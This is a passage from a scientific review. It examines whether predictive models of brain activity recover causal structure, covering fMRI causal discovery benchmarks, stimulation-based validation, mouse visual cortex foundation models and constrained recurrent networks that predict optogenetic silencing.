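Recent methods do much better on simulated fMRI. *CausalMoE* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a very large forecasting model that also turns each stretch of signal into text and an image for pretrained language and vision models to process. The model compared favourably with competing methods in 22 of the 28 settings in the simulations of Smith and colleagues.

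Liu and colleagues list these data among their "real-world" tests, but the data are simulated. The simulations have been public for years, so Liu and colleagues cannot rule out that the pretrained models were trained on them. They add that the method, like Granger causality, identifies predictive dependencies rather than the effects of interventions.

Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Causal Discovery from Indirect Neuroimaging Observations*, instead trained a network on simulated brains whose connections they knew. Their method, INCAMA, first estimates the neural activity behind the blood-flow signal and then infers directed connections between 68 cortical regions. They score it with F1, which combines precision (the share of returned connections that are real) and recall (the share of real connections that the method returns):

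F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

On simulated fMRI, INCAMA reached an F1 of 0.61, while three other methods (Granger causality, a related regression method and a fast version of dynamic causal modelling) scored between 0.23 and 0.26. INCAMA had an advantage because it was trained on simulations similar to the test, and the other methods had no such training. Its score hardly changed when Bae and colleagues altered the simulated blood-flow response by 20%, so its performance did not depend on one exact response. But moving from a simulator to a brain is a much larger change.

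The method also uses changes in connection strength over time, much as invariant causal prediction uses differences between environments. This raised F1 from 0.25 to 0.64 on simulated EEG but made almost no difference on simulated fMRI, probably because the slow blood-flow signal blurs the changes.

Bae and colleagues applied INCAMA, without retraining, to real scans of 1,079 people performing movements. The true network was unknown, so they counted how many of 12 well-established connections between visual and motor regions the method found. Recall was 0.61, compared with 0.15 for Granger causality and 0.14 for random guessing, but precision was only 0.011 and F1 was 0.022.

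INCAMA returned roughly 665 connections, about 15% of the 4,556 possible directed connections among 68 regions. On average, about seven of these were on the list of 12 known connections, whereas a random choice of the same size would include fewer than two. The rest may be right or wrong, because the list contains only a few of the brain's connections. Bae and colleagues therefore treat the result as a plausibility check and not as evidence for individual connections.

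*SCDM* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for large networks that shares one forecasting model across all regions. On simulated fMRI with 100 regions, the method had an AUC of 0.87, against 0.66 for the best rival. On a 1,000-variable simulation that included hidden regional drivers, it reached 0.65 within the allotted time. Two older methods did slightly better on simulated EEG.

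Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when an input that is not a cause becomes highly correlated with a true cause. In 5 of 30 runs, the method ranked the false connection above the true one. This resembles the error Das and Fiete described, and it arises because a forecasting model can use either of two nearly identical signals.

### What a benchmark score measures

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, examined how far success in one simulation carries over to another. They tested 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems, none of them a brain. Of these, 1,000 were synthetic networks, 100 described everyday processes such as hospital care, and 100 contained scientific formulas. They also used 13 real data sets with published causal networks, including data from the light tunnel that Kostin and colleagues used. The three methods below had all trained in advance on other systems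 with known causes:

| Method | Synthetic (F1) | Everyday processes (F1) | Scientific formulas (F1) | Real data (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

FoundCause was the most accurate of the three in every kind of simulation and the least accurate on real data. This may be because the simulations resembled the systems it had trained on. However, the published networks used to score accuracy on real data come from experts or experiments and may contain errors, which could explain some of the drop.

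Older methods often did little better than a control that puts the variables in a random order and regresses each one on those before it. The control scored 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 on the three kinds of simulation. The PC algorithm scored 0.31, 0.33 and 0.22, and LiNGAM scored 0.21, 0.20 and 0.24. LiNGAM did relatively well where effects were linear and additive, as it assumes.

More observations helped only up to a point. In synthetic networks with 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 rose from 0.43 with 100 samples to 0.64 with 1,000, but increasing the number to 10,000 added only 0.02. Li and colleagues also replaced 200 of 1,000 ordinary samples with samples from interventions. This raised TabCausal's F1 from 0.47 to 0.53 on the systems with scientific formulas but made no difference on the synthetic ones. Interventions can in principle determine the direction of an arrow, but a method also has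 to use them well.

### Checks against real stimulation

Simulations cannot show whether a method works on a real brain, because the brain may violate assumptions that the simulator and the method share. *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research* (2018) describes brain stimulation, through the skull or with implanted electrodes, as a way to go beyond correlation.

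Dubois and colleagues (2020), in *Causal mapping of emotion networks in the human brain*, combined the two approaches. They inferred causal networks from two large sets of resting fMRI scans, and they scanned neurosurgical patients while electrically stimulating the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The responses to stimulation show which regions the amygdala can influence, directly or through others, and so which inferred networks are possible. They present the patients as case studies and the results as initial findings. Their work shows that this check is feasible in people, but it does not measure how often inferred causal connections are correct.

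Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, ran a more direct test. They implanted a grid of 96 electrodes in a 4-by-4 mm patch of prefrontal cortex and recorded its activity while monkeys sat awake in the dark. They used only these recordings to estimate how strongly the neurons near each electrode influenced the neurons near every other electrode. They then stimulated single electrodes for 120 milliseconds and measured how much activity changed at the others.

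The estimates came from convergent cross-mapping, which tests whether X drives Y by reconstructing X from Y, the reverse of usual forecasting. This is possible because, if X drives Y, the history of Y contains traces of X. If Y does not drive X, reconstructing Y from X should work less well. In a simulated network with one-way connections, the method identified the correct direction.

In both monkeys, the estimated influence was greater for pairs of electrodes where stimulation had a significant effect than for pairs where it did not. Distance alone could explain this, because nearby neurons tend both to be active together and to respond to each other's stimulation. But the relation remained after Nejatbakhsh and colleagues removed the effect of distance from both measures. Their method also predicted the effects of stimulation better than Granger causality and other methods based on information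 theory.

This is good evidence that recordings of an undisturbed brain can help predict the effects of an intervention absent from those recordings. The prediction was fairly modest, though. It was about which sites would change more, not in which direction, and the pulses were brief and weak. Stimulation may also activate unrecorded neurons that connect two electrode sites, so a correct prediction does not establish a direct link between them.

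### Perturbing a model that only learned to predict

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain*, used a purely predictive model to estimate causal influence. For each of 800 people, they trained a neural network to predict the next fMRI image from the previous three. Then they raised the activity of one region in the network's input and recorded how the prediction for every other region changed. Repeating this for all 360 regions gave a directed map, with positive numbers for excitation and negative ones for inhibition.

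They first checked the method on three simulated systems with known wiring. In the first and the last, they could also measure the true effects by perturbing the system itself:

- In a simulated neural network, the estimated and true effects had a correlation of 0.95.
- In simulated fMRI with 5 to 10 regions and nine wiring patterns, the true effects were not available, so they scored only whether the method detected the connections in the wiring. The AUC was close to 1, higher than for Granger causality or dynamic causal modelling.
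- In a model of 66 brain regions with wiring taken from human anatomy, the estimates matched the true effects better than those of Granger causality did.

With real scans, Luo and colleagues fed each network's predictions back into it to generate artificial recordings. Averaged over the 800 people, the correlations between regions in these recordings closely matched those in the real scans (r = 0.97). They take this as a sign that the network has captured how regions interact and can be used as a substitute for the brain.

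A match of this kind cannot rule out a hidden common cause. In the previous section's example, an unrecorded region H drives X after one time step and Y after two. With all variances equal to 1, the best forecast of Y_t from the recorded signals is ½ · X_{t−1}. Raising X by 1 in this forecasting model raises the predicted Y by 0.5, but stimulating X in the brain would not change Y. Run forward with suitable noise, the model still reproduces every correlation between X and Y exactly, so it would score perfectly on this check even though its causal estimate is wrong.

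The high scores in simulation do not settle this either, because the networks were trained on signals from every region of the simulated system. Real scans combine the activity of millions of neurons into each region's signal. In a linear system, the virtual perturbation gives the same values as the coefficients of a Granger regression. It has the advantage of handling nonlinear effects and giving each influence a size and a sign, but it still relies on the assumption that no important signal is missing.

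The comparison with real stimulation is therefore the most important part of the validation. Luo and colleagues compared their map with a map of cortico-cortical evoked potentials. Researchers obtain these by sending a single electrical pulse through an electrode inside the skull and recording the response elsewhere in the cortex (*Local and distant responses to single pulse electrical stimulation*). They found that the two maps strongly resembled each other, so the model's responses contain information about how activity spreads in real brains.

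A resemblance between whole maps is weaker evidence than a correct prediction for each connection. Two maps can agree mainly because both show strong effects between nearby regions, so Nejatbakhsh and colleagues removed the effect of distance. Virtual perturbation would also need to predict the evoked responses better than ordinary correlations between regions do. Otherwise, the directions it adds might be wrong without lowering the overall match. A good match for single pulses would not show that the model works for the long, repeated stimulation used in treatment, which may move the brain far from the resting states in the training data.

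### Correct links and accurate forecasts

Even a reliable score for recovered connections would not tell us how well a model predicts after a shift. F1 counts every connection equally, but connections differ in how much they affect the forecast. Suppose a target has a strong cause and a weak one:

Y := X₁ + 0.1 · X₃ + noise

The inputs are independent, and all the variances are 1. One model includes only X₁ and another only X₃, so each has found one of the two connections, and both have an F1 of 0.67. Their forecast errors depend on the conditions:

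| Model | F1 | Error in the original setting | Error with X₃ held at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only X₁ | 0.67 | 1.01 | 5 |
| Only X₃ | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |

In the original setting, leaving out the weak connection hardly matters. If a stimulator holds X₃ at 20, leaving it out causes larger errors than leaving out the stronger one. Predicting which missing or false connections will cause errors requires knowing their strengths and what the shift will change.

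A few of these studies tested both how well models recovered connections and how well they made predictions. Liu and colleagues found that removing any of three main components from CausalMoE made it worse at recovering connections and at forecasting. Luo and colleagues compared several types of network on the simulated 66-region brain, and the type that best reproduced the correlations between regions also gave the best causal estimates. Both studies tested forecasts or correlations only on the same system and under the same conditions as the training data, where even a model with a wrong causal link can do well.

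Nejatbakhsh and colleagues tested predictions under a shift from rest to stimulation, but nobody knows the true connections between the neurons they recorded. In a simulation, where the true network is known, researchers could fit several models to undisturbed activity, score their inferred connections against that network, and compare their forecasts after silencing a region or changing its inputs. If the models with more accurate connections also had smaller forecast errors after the change, that would be direct evidence that recovering causal structure improves generalisation.

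## Predicting visual cortex responses to new kinds of images

To build a purely predictive model of visual cortex, researchers show an animal thousands of images or hours of video, record the neurons' responses, and fit a network to minimise prediction error. They do not try to recover the connections between the neurons. Some of these models still predict responses well for kinds of stimuli that were absent from training, which makes them the strongest case against the view that generalisation requires a causal model.

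### One network for many mice

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice. They pooled more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video from eight of the mice, covering about 66,000 neurons, and trained one network on all of it. The network has four modules:

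- The perspective module uses a camera recording of the eye to work out how the screen appears from the mouse's position.
- The modulation module turns running speed and pupil size into an estimate of the mouse's state.
- The core combines the outputs of the first two modules into 512 visual features at each location in the scene. It contains most of the network's capacity, including recurrent layers that carry information from one moment to the next.
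- The readout predicts each neuron's activity from the core's features at one location, the centre of the neuron's receptive field (the part of the scene it responds to).

The readout's formula for a neuron is

predicted activity = exp(w · h + c)

where h contains the 512 features at that location, w the neuron's weights and c a constant. Although the modules loosely follow the biology, no anatomical data constrain them. Removing either the perspective or the modulation module lowered accuracy by less than 3%, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over earlier models to the larger training set.

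They then froze the core and fitted the other three modules to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of natural video from each. The comparison model was the same network trained from scratch on each new mouse's data alone. Both models are therefore purely predictive, and the test changes the animal and, in most cases, the kind of stimulus.

The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, averaged over repeats, divided by the correlation a perfect model could reach given the neuron's noise. On new natural videos, the models with the shared core passed a median score of 0.65 in every mouse with less than 30 minutes of training data, while the models trained on one mouse needed more than 60. On drifting Gabor patches, small sets of stripes that fade at the edges, the models with the shared core scored above 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of natural video. The single-mouse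 models needed more than an hour to match that. The models with the shared core also did better on still photographs, flashing dots, drifting noise and moving dots. No part of either model had been trained on these stimuli.

Wang and colleagues also showed drifting noise to three mice and to models of those mice, and compared the orientation each neuron preferred with the orientation its model counterpart preferred. The median difference was 4 degrees for the 11% of neurons with the strongest tuning in the model, and 7 degrees when they included 43% of the neurons. So the model can replace some experiments on the animal, at least for neurons with clear preferences.

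A successor, *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), used far more data, training networks on more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. Accuracy kept improving with more recordings, but enlarging the network beyond 80 million parameters hardly helped. The best model beat the winner of a 2023 competition for predicting responses to video, with a correlation of 0.33 against 0.29 (uncorrected for noise). However, the training data included Gabor patches, flashing dots, drifting noise and moving dots, so the model's success is weaker evidence that it can predict responses to unfamiliar kinds of stimuli.

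### What the readout weights reveal about anatomy

Wang and colleagues' model also contains information about anatomy. The MICrONS project recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, then reconstructed the same tissue with an electron microscope. Wang and colleagues fitted the readout to these neurons and trained a simple classifier to predict anatomical labels from each neuron's 512 weights. The classifier identified which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68% balanced accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. For 11 cell types, it reached 32%, compared with 9% for guessing.

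Adding the weights to a classifier that already used neurons' depth significantly improved its predictions of cell type. This test was needed because cell types lie at different depths and depth affects recording quality, so the weights might have predicted cell type only by reflecting depth. Companion studies used the weights to predict the shape of some neurons' dendrites. They also predicted which neurons form synapses with each other, more accurately than was possible from physical proximity alone.

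This falls short of recovering the wiring. The network received no anatomical data, but the classifier learned from neurons with known labels. Its success shows that a neuron's visual preferences correlate with its type and location. Similarly, if neurons with similar preferences connect more often, similar weights are evidence of a connection, but they do not show its direction or how strongly one neuron affects the other.

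### Where image models fail

Other image models have generalised much less well. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, tested 38 networks on recordings from three macaques' V4, an area midway along the pathway for recognising objects. Nearly all the networks were trained on photographs, most of them to classify objects, and none were trained on brain recordings. Ren and Bashivan kept each network fixed and fitted a regression to predict each neuron's responses from the network's internal activity.

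The regressions were fitted using pictures of objects, such as cars and faces, on random photographic backgrounds. The out-of-distribution images were abstract patterns that an earlier study had synthesised to drive particular neurons strongly. Across the networks, the typical correlation between predicted and recorded responses fell from 0.78 on held-out object pictures to 0.49 on the patterns. With ResNet50, a widely used network, the correlation was above 0.6 at 85% of the recording sites for object pictures, but at only 38% for the patterns.

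The choice of network made a large difference, with scores on the patterns ranging from 0.35 to 0.61:

| Change to the network | Object pictures | Synthetic patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Depth raised from 18 to 50 layers | Better | Better |
| Depth raised from 50 to 101 layers | Slightly better | Slightly better |
| Momentum Contrast, which learns without labels | No significant gain | Much better |
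| Training on larger image collections than ImageNet | Worse | Worse |

The five networks that scored best on the patterns had all undergone adversarial training, which uses images with tiny alterations chosen to mislead the network. But across all the networks, the score on the patterns did not correlate significantly with accuracy on such altered images, or with accuracy at recognising objects in sketches, paintings or corrupted photographs. So a network can generalise well at its own task without generalising better as a model of neurons.

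Much smaller changes in the images can also cause large errors. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) showed 8,233 natural images to seven macaques and recorded mainly from inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of the same pathway. They predicted the responses using regressions on eight pretrained networks, but held out for testing the quarter of the images with the highest contrast, saturation or another simple property. The models explained only 20% to 66% as much of the explainable variance in these images as in randomly held-out ones, which is roughly 45% to 81% in terms of correlation.

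Predictions tended to be less accurate for test images farther from their nearest training images in a pretrained network's feature space. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.45, so distance accounts for part of the drop in accuracy.

One likely cause is that features occur together in natural images. Suppose a neuron responds only to feature F₁, but F₁ and F₂ are almost equal in every training image:

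response := F₁

The penalty in ridge regression then gives each feature a weight of about ½. The model's predictions are nearly perfect for the training images and for held-out images of the same kind. But for a synthetic image with F₁ = 2 and F₂ = 0, the model predicts a response of 1 when the true response is 2.

Ren and Bashivan's results fit this explanation. For many neurons, features from a network's early layers predicted responses to the object pictures almost as well as later features did, but the later features transferred much better to the patterns. Regressions fitted to the patterns instead of the object pictures predicted the patterns better but failed almost completely on the object pictures. Neither set of images varied enough to identify a function that works for both. Even models with nearly identical scores often made different predictions for individual images.

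The results for mice and macaques are not directly comparable, because the studies used different stimuli and scores. Wang and colleagues also trained the whole network on neural responses, while the macaque studies fitted only the final regression to such responses. The mouse model's success may therefore depend on its large and varied recordings, and purely predictive models in general may not do as well.

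### Images designed to excite one neuron

Held-out images test a model only on what is already in the collection. In a closed-loop test, researchers use the model to design new images and then show them to the same animal. Walker, Sinz and their colleagues introduced such a test, the inception loop, in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019).

On the first day, the researchers showed about 5,000 natural images to a mouse and recorded more than 2,000 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Overnight, they trained a network to predict the neurons' responses and chose 150 neurons that it predicted reasonably well. For each neuron, they started from a random image and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase the predicted response. Over the following days, they showed the finished images to the same neurons. They did this with five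 mice.

This is harder than predicting responses to held-out images because the search favours images whose responses the model overestimates. Suppose a model greatly overestimates the response to one image in a thousand. A random test of 100 images has about a 90% chance of including none of these, but a search for the highest predicted response tends to find them. The designed images may also look unlike anything in the training set. Walker and Sinz therefore did not assume that the neurons would respond as predicted.

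Most of them did respond more strongly to the designed images than to the alternatives:

| Alternative image | Neurons tested | Designed image stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 new natural images, cropped to match | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
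| The same natural image, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with Gabor patches matters most for the debate about causal models. Standard theories of V1 imply that a Gabor patch is the best stimulus, but the designed images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. Researchers thus used a purely predictive network to find stimuli that these theories did not predict. However, they used the same network to choose the best Gabor patch for each neuron, and those choices may have been poor. The comparison with the linear model does not have this problem, because the researchers used the linear model itself to choose its images. Both results apply only to neurons whose responses the models already predicted reasonably well.

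Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. For each neuron, they designed 20 images that differed as much as possible from one another while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of the response to the neuron's best image. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the images produced about 75% of that response on average. The shortfall was statistically significant, and it may have arisen because the search tends to select images for which the model overestimates the response. But images that differed from the best one by the same amount in random directions produced much weaker responses. The model had therefore correctly predicted which changes to an image would still leave a neuron responding strongly.

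### Changing the image and changing the neurons

Closed-loop experiments are perturbation tests in which the intervention is on the image. A purely predictive model can pass them because its training data already came from interventions on the image. Nothing in the mouse's brain influenced which picture appeared next, so no confounder could link the picture to the response. It follows that

average response when the image is s = average response when an experimenter sets the image to s

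A network that predicts visual cortex responses from images alone is already a causal predictor, because the image is a cause of the response and contains none of its effects. The network can still learn the wrong function, and fixing that takes more varied images or better assumptions about the function. A wiring diagram might supply such assumptions, but the network can learn how images affect responses without one.

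The equality does not cover the other inputs to these models. Wang and colleagues, like Walker and Sinz, gave their networks the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which they measured but did not control. A mouse with wide pupils is often alert. If eye drops widened the pupils, the network might predict the activity of an alert mouse, even though the drops had not made the mouse more alert.

Interventions on the neurons themselves are a larger gap. Let S be the contrast of an image, A and B the activity of two neurons measured from their resting levels, and H an unrecorded fluctuation in the brain. Compare two circuits:

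Circuit 1: A := S + H and B := A + noise

Circuit 2: A := S + H and B := S + H + noise

In circuit 1, neuron A drives neuron B. In circuit 2, the two are not connected but receive the same input. If the noise and H have the same distributions in both circuits, every image produces the same joint activity in both, including the trial-to-trial correlations. At a contrast of 4, both neurons have an average activity of 4 in either circuit. If an experimenter then holds A at 0, B's average drops to 0 in circuit 1 but stays at 4 in circuit 2.

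Even showing every possible image would not distinguish these two circuits, just as passive recording could not distinguish Models A and B in the first section. A perfect model of the responses would therefore leave open both what happens when someone silences a neuron and the value of b, the sensitivity to stimulation in the equation of García Alanis and colleagues.

The network of Wang and colleagues cannot represent such an effect between recorded neurons. Its readout computes each neuron's activity from the core's output, without using the activity of the other neurons, so setting one neuron to zero does not change the others. This happens to be correct for circuit 2 but not for circuit 1.

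Using recorded neurons as inputs does not solve the problem. Willeke and colleagues also trained their model to predict some neurons from others. Given the activity of 256 neurons, it predicted the rest with an average correlation of 0.29, which rose to 0.37 when it also received the video. But the experimenter controlled only the video, so the relation between the neurons was observed, not tested by intervention. In both circuits, the best prediction of B from A and S is A. A model that had learned this would predict that silencing A also silences B, which is false in circuit 2.

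One could instead delete part of the core to predict the effect of silencing a brain area, but this requires the core's parts to correspond to brain areas. In *Manifolds and Modules*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) showed Wang and colleagues' network drifting stripes, lines and dots, and compared its stages with recordings from the mouse retina and V1. Some units in the early layers responded strongly to every stimulus because of an artefact at the edges of the image, and the retina has no such cells. The recurrent layers distinguished the stimuli best, but their activity followed simpler paths over time than activity in V1. The readout matched the real neurons by combining many specialised features, which Bertram and colleagues do not consider a biologically plausible mechanism.

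Wang and colleagues did not design the network's stages to match particular brain areas. The network predicts responses well without such a match, but deleting a stage has no clear counterpart in the mouse. They also say their model covers only parts of the visual system "under passive viewing conditions". None of their tests silenced or stimulated a neuron, so the model's accuracy on new stimuli is no evidence of how well it would predict the results of a silencing experiment.

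## Predicting what happens when a mouse brain area is switched off

Sourmpis and colleagues compared two networks, a generic, purely predictive one and a mechanistic one constrained by known biology. Both include connections between neurons, which the model of mouse visual cortex lacks, and both learned only from undisturbed activity. In simulated circuits and in mice, the generic network fitted ordinary trials better but predicted the effects of silencing less accurately.

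### Recurrent networks, light and Dale's law

In a recurrent network, neurons feed activity back to one another, so activity at each moment depends on activity a moment earlier:

h_t = φ(W · h_{t−1} + U · x_t + b)

Here h_t is the activity of all the neurons at time t and x_t is the stimulus. W contains the connections between neurons, U contains the effect of the stimulus on each neuron, and b contains a constant for each neuron. The function φ is an S-shaped curve that keeps activity within limits. Each simulated neuron stands for one recorded neuron, and training adjusts the connections until the two have similar activity. In the generic network, any connection may be positive or negative.

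Real neurons have less freedom. According to Dale's law, a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain that this is because a neuron releases the same type of transmitter at all its synapses. In the equation, all the outgoing weights of a neuron then have the same sign. The constrained network of Sourmpis and colleagues follows Dale's law and three other rules:

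- Inhibitory neurons connect only to neurons in their own area.
- Connections between areas are sparse, because training penalises them.
- Neurons fire separate spikes instead of having a smoothly varying level of activity.

The rule about local inhibition is a reasonable approximation for the part of mouse cortex that processes whisker touch. *Dissection of brain-wide resting-state and functional somatosensory circuits by fMRI with optogenetic silencing* reports that long-range connections from inhibitory neurons are negligible there.

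These rules matter for silencing because researchers usually silence a cortical area through its inhibitory neurons. They use mice whose inhibitory neurons carry a light-sensitive channel, so light makes these neurons fire and suppress the excitatory neurons around them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, found that even weak light could reduce the firing of nearby excitatory neurons by more than 80%. Sourmpis and colleagues imitate the light by injecting a strong current into all the inhibitory neurons of one simulated area. Their prediction therefore depends on how the model's inhibitory neurons affect other neurons, which ordinary recordings may not reveal.

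A small example shows why. Suppose the excitatory and inhibitory neurons of area B always rise and fall together on ordinary trials, so their activities E and I are equal. A neuron in area A in fact receives an input of 0.5 · E from area B. Three fitted rules for this input would be equally accurate on ordinary trials:

| Fitted rule | Ordinary trial (E = I = 2) | Light on area B (E = 0, I = 6) |
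|---|---|---|
| 0.5 · E | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 · E − I | 1 | −6 |
| −0.5 · E + I | 1 | 6 |

The light makes excitatory (E) and inhibitory (I) activity diverge for the first time, and only the first rule still predicts the result correctly. The second rule obeys Dale's law but lets inhibitory neurons reach another area. The third does the same but breaks Dale's law, and it predicts that silencing area B will excite area A. Dale's law also matters within area B. Without it, the model's "inhibitory" neurons could excite their neighbours, so the simulated light might activate area B instead of silencing it.

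### Two circuits with the same activity

Sourmpis and colleagues first tested the networks on simulated circuits, where they knew the right answer. They built the feedforward and recurrent circuits from the first section with 250 spiking neurons in area A and 250 in area B. Only the recurrent circuit has connections from B back to A. They adjusted both circuits to produce the same average activity in each neuron and the same mix of responses. On about half of the trials a stimulus briefly activates both areas, which counts as a hit, and on the rest both stay quiet.

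Such ambiguity also occurs with real recordings. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, modelled neurons in monkeys that had to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on the context. In one model, the context changed the interactions within prefrontal cortex, while in the other it changed only the input from elsewhere. Both models fitted the recordings about equally well.

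Sourmpis and colleagues fitted a generic and a constrained network to 1,000 trials from each circuit and tested them on another 1,000. Matching average activity was not enough, because a network that responded at half strength on every trial would have the right average but no hits or misses. They therefore also compared single trials. Trial 17 in the network has no natural counterpart in the recordings, so they paired simulated and recorded trials in whatever way made the total difference smallest:

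distance = min over pairings of Σ (simulated activity − recorded activity)²

The sum runs over all pairs of trials and all moments, using the average activity of each area.

On ordinary test trials from the feedforward circuit, the distance was 0.16 for the generic network and 0.19 for the constrained one, so choosing a model by its fit would have favoured the generic network. Sourmpis and colleagues then activated or silenced area B for 40 milliseconds around the stimulus and examined the response in area A. Averaged over both circuits, the distance under perturbation was 1.19 for the generic network and 0.26 for the constrained one (p = 0.0003).

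The constrained network also predicted changes in the hit rate much better than the generic one. A hit was defined by the activity of area A alone. Silencing area B does not change the hit rate in the feedforward circuit and lowers it by only 3 percentage points in the recurrent one. In the generic network, silencing area B turned every trial into a hit. Across all perturbations, the generic network's predicted change in hit rate was wrong by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the constrained network. The generic network's error was close to the largest possible when the true hit rate stays near 50%.

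The constrained network did not recover the full wiring, and Sourmpis and colleagues say their method is not suited to identifying individual synapses. But they checked for an early rise in area A's activity after activating area B, which only the recurrent circuit should show. Reproducing this difference seemed to require all four rules, and they describe the result as subtle and probably harder to reproduce than the main one.

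### Removing one rule at a time

To find out which rules were responsible, Sourmpis and colleagues removed them one at a time and fitted the network again. They also tried training without the comparison of single trials. The distances were as follows, with lower values better:

| Network | Feedforward, ordinary | Feedforward, perturbed | Recurrent, ordinary | Recurrent, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
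| All four rules | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Without sparse connections | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Without single-trial matching | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement. Sourmpis and colleagues give the same reason as in the small example, which is that with both rules, a stimulated neuron's direct effect on its targets always has the right sign and stays in the right area. Without Dale's law, the recurrent circuit had a higher average error than the generic network, so adding only some of the rules may not help. But the results varied a lot between random starting values, and the 95% confidence interval around 2.21 is plus or minus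 1.60.

Removing the penalty on connections between areas made predictions much worse on average for the feedforward circuit (again with a very wide interval) and slightly better for the recurrent one. This makes sense if the penalty pushes the network towards having no feedback from B to A, which is correct only for the feedforward circuit. Overall, Sourmpis and colleagues found no significant benefit from the penalty.

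Spikes did not clearly help either. A reviewer for the journal *eLife* objected that the first version of the paper claimed an advantage for spiking that none of its figures supported, and asked for more simulations or a retraction of the claim. Sourmpis and colleagues agreed that the improvement was not significant (p = 0.31) and rewrote the passage. They suspect that spikes would matter more for perturbations that depend on precise timing.

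The table is strong evidence that ordinary fit is a poor way to choose between these networks. All the networks except the one without single-trial matching have ordinary distances between 0.16 and 0.20, but their perturbed distances range from 0.19 to 2.21. The network without single-trial matching has by far the worst ordinary fit, yet it predicts perturbations much better than the generic network.

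A network can fit ordinary trials well and also predict the effects of silencing well. The network without spikes comes within 0.01 of the generic network on ordinary trials and still does well under perturbation. Sourmpis and colleagues attribute the constrained network's poorer fit to the difficulty of training it. The signs of its connections are fixed, and spikes jump between 0 and 1, so the training method has to approximate how a small change in a connection affects the output.

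Better training methods might remove this disadvantage. Wang and colleagues write that earlier attempts to impose Dale's law often made networks unstable or less accurate. Their own network obeys the law and matched an unconstrained one on 20 cognitive tasks, because it learns during training which neurons excite and which inhibit. A model of silencing would need an extra constraint to use this method, because the simulated light has to act on the same neurons that are inhibitory in the animal.

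### Silencing six areas in mice

For the test on real brains, Sourmpis and colleagues used recordings from *Rapid suppression and sustained activation of distinct cortical regions* (Esmaeili, Tamura and colleagues, 2021). On half of the trials, the experimenters briefly deflected one of a mouse's whiskers. One second later a tone sounded, and the mouse could then lick a spout for water. On the other half there was no deflection, and licking led to a time-out. Trained mice licked on 67% of trials with a deflection and about 20% of trials without one.

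The data set contains 6,182 recorded units, most of them probably single neurons, from 12 brain areas in 18 mice. Sourmpis and colleagues modelled the six cortical areas most relevant to the task, with 250 neurons each. They used the shape of a neuron's spikes to classify it as excitatory or inhibitory. Esmaeili and colleagues had recorded only two areas at a time, so the 1,500-neuron network combines neurons recorded in different sessions.

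The network also produces a simulated jaw movement, which a classifier labels as a lick or not. The classifier was trained on the jaw movements of real mice and identified licks correctly 94% of the time. Sourmpis and colleagues could then compare the network with experiments in which Esmaeili and colleagues had silenced one area at a time, around the deflection, during the delay or after the tone.

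| Measure | Generic network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from recorded activity, ordinary trials | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Error in predicted change in licking, silenced trials | 21 points | 16 points |

The ranking reversed again, and Dale's law and local inhibition again best explained the improvement. Here too, the network without spikes had almost the same ordinary fit as the generic one (0.64). Spikes seemed to improve predictions for silencing slightly, but the penalty on connections between areas did not.

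The evidence from Sourmpis and colleagues is much weaker in mice than in simulations. *eLife*'s editors called it compelling, which is fair for the simulations, but in mice the constrained network's advantage shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5, and its predictions were still wrong by 16 points on average. The comparison also does not show how much better either network is than a simple guess, such as that silencing never changes how often a mouse licks.

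The advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but this p-value describes variation between networks fitted from different random starting points. Sourmpis and colleagues used between three and six starting points for each version. The p-value therefore indicates that the advantage is unlikely to come from lucky starting values, but it does not show whether the advantage would appear in other mice or another task.

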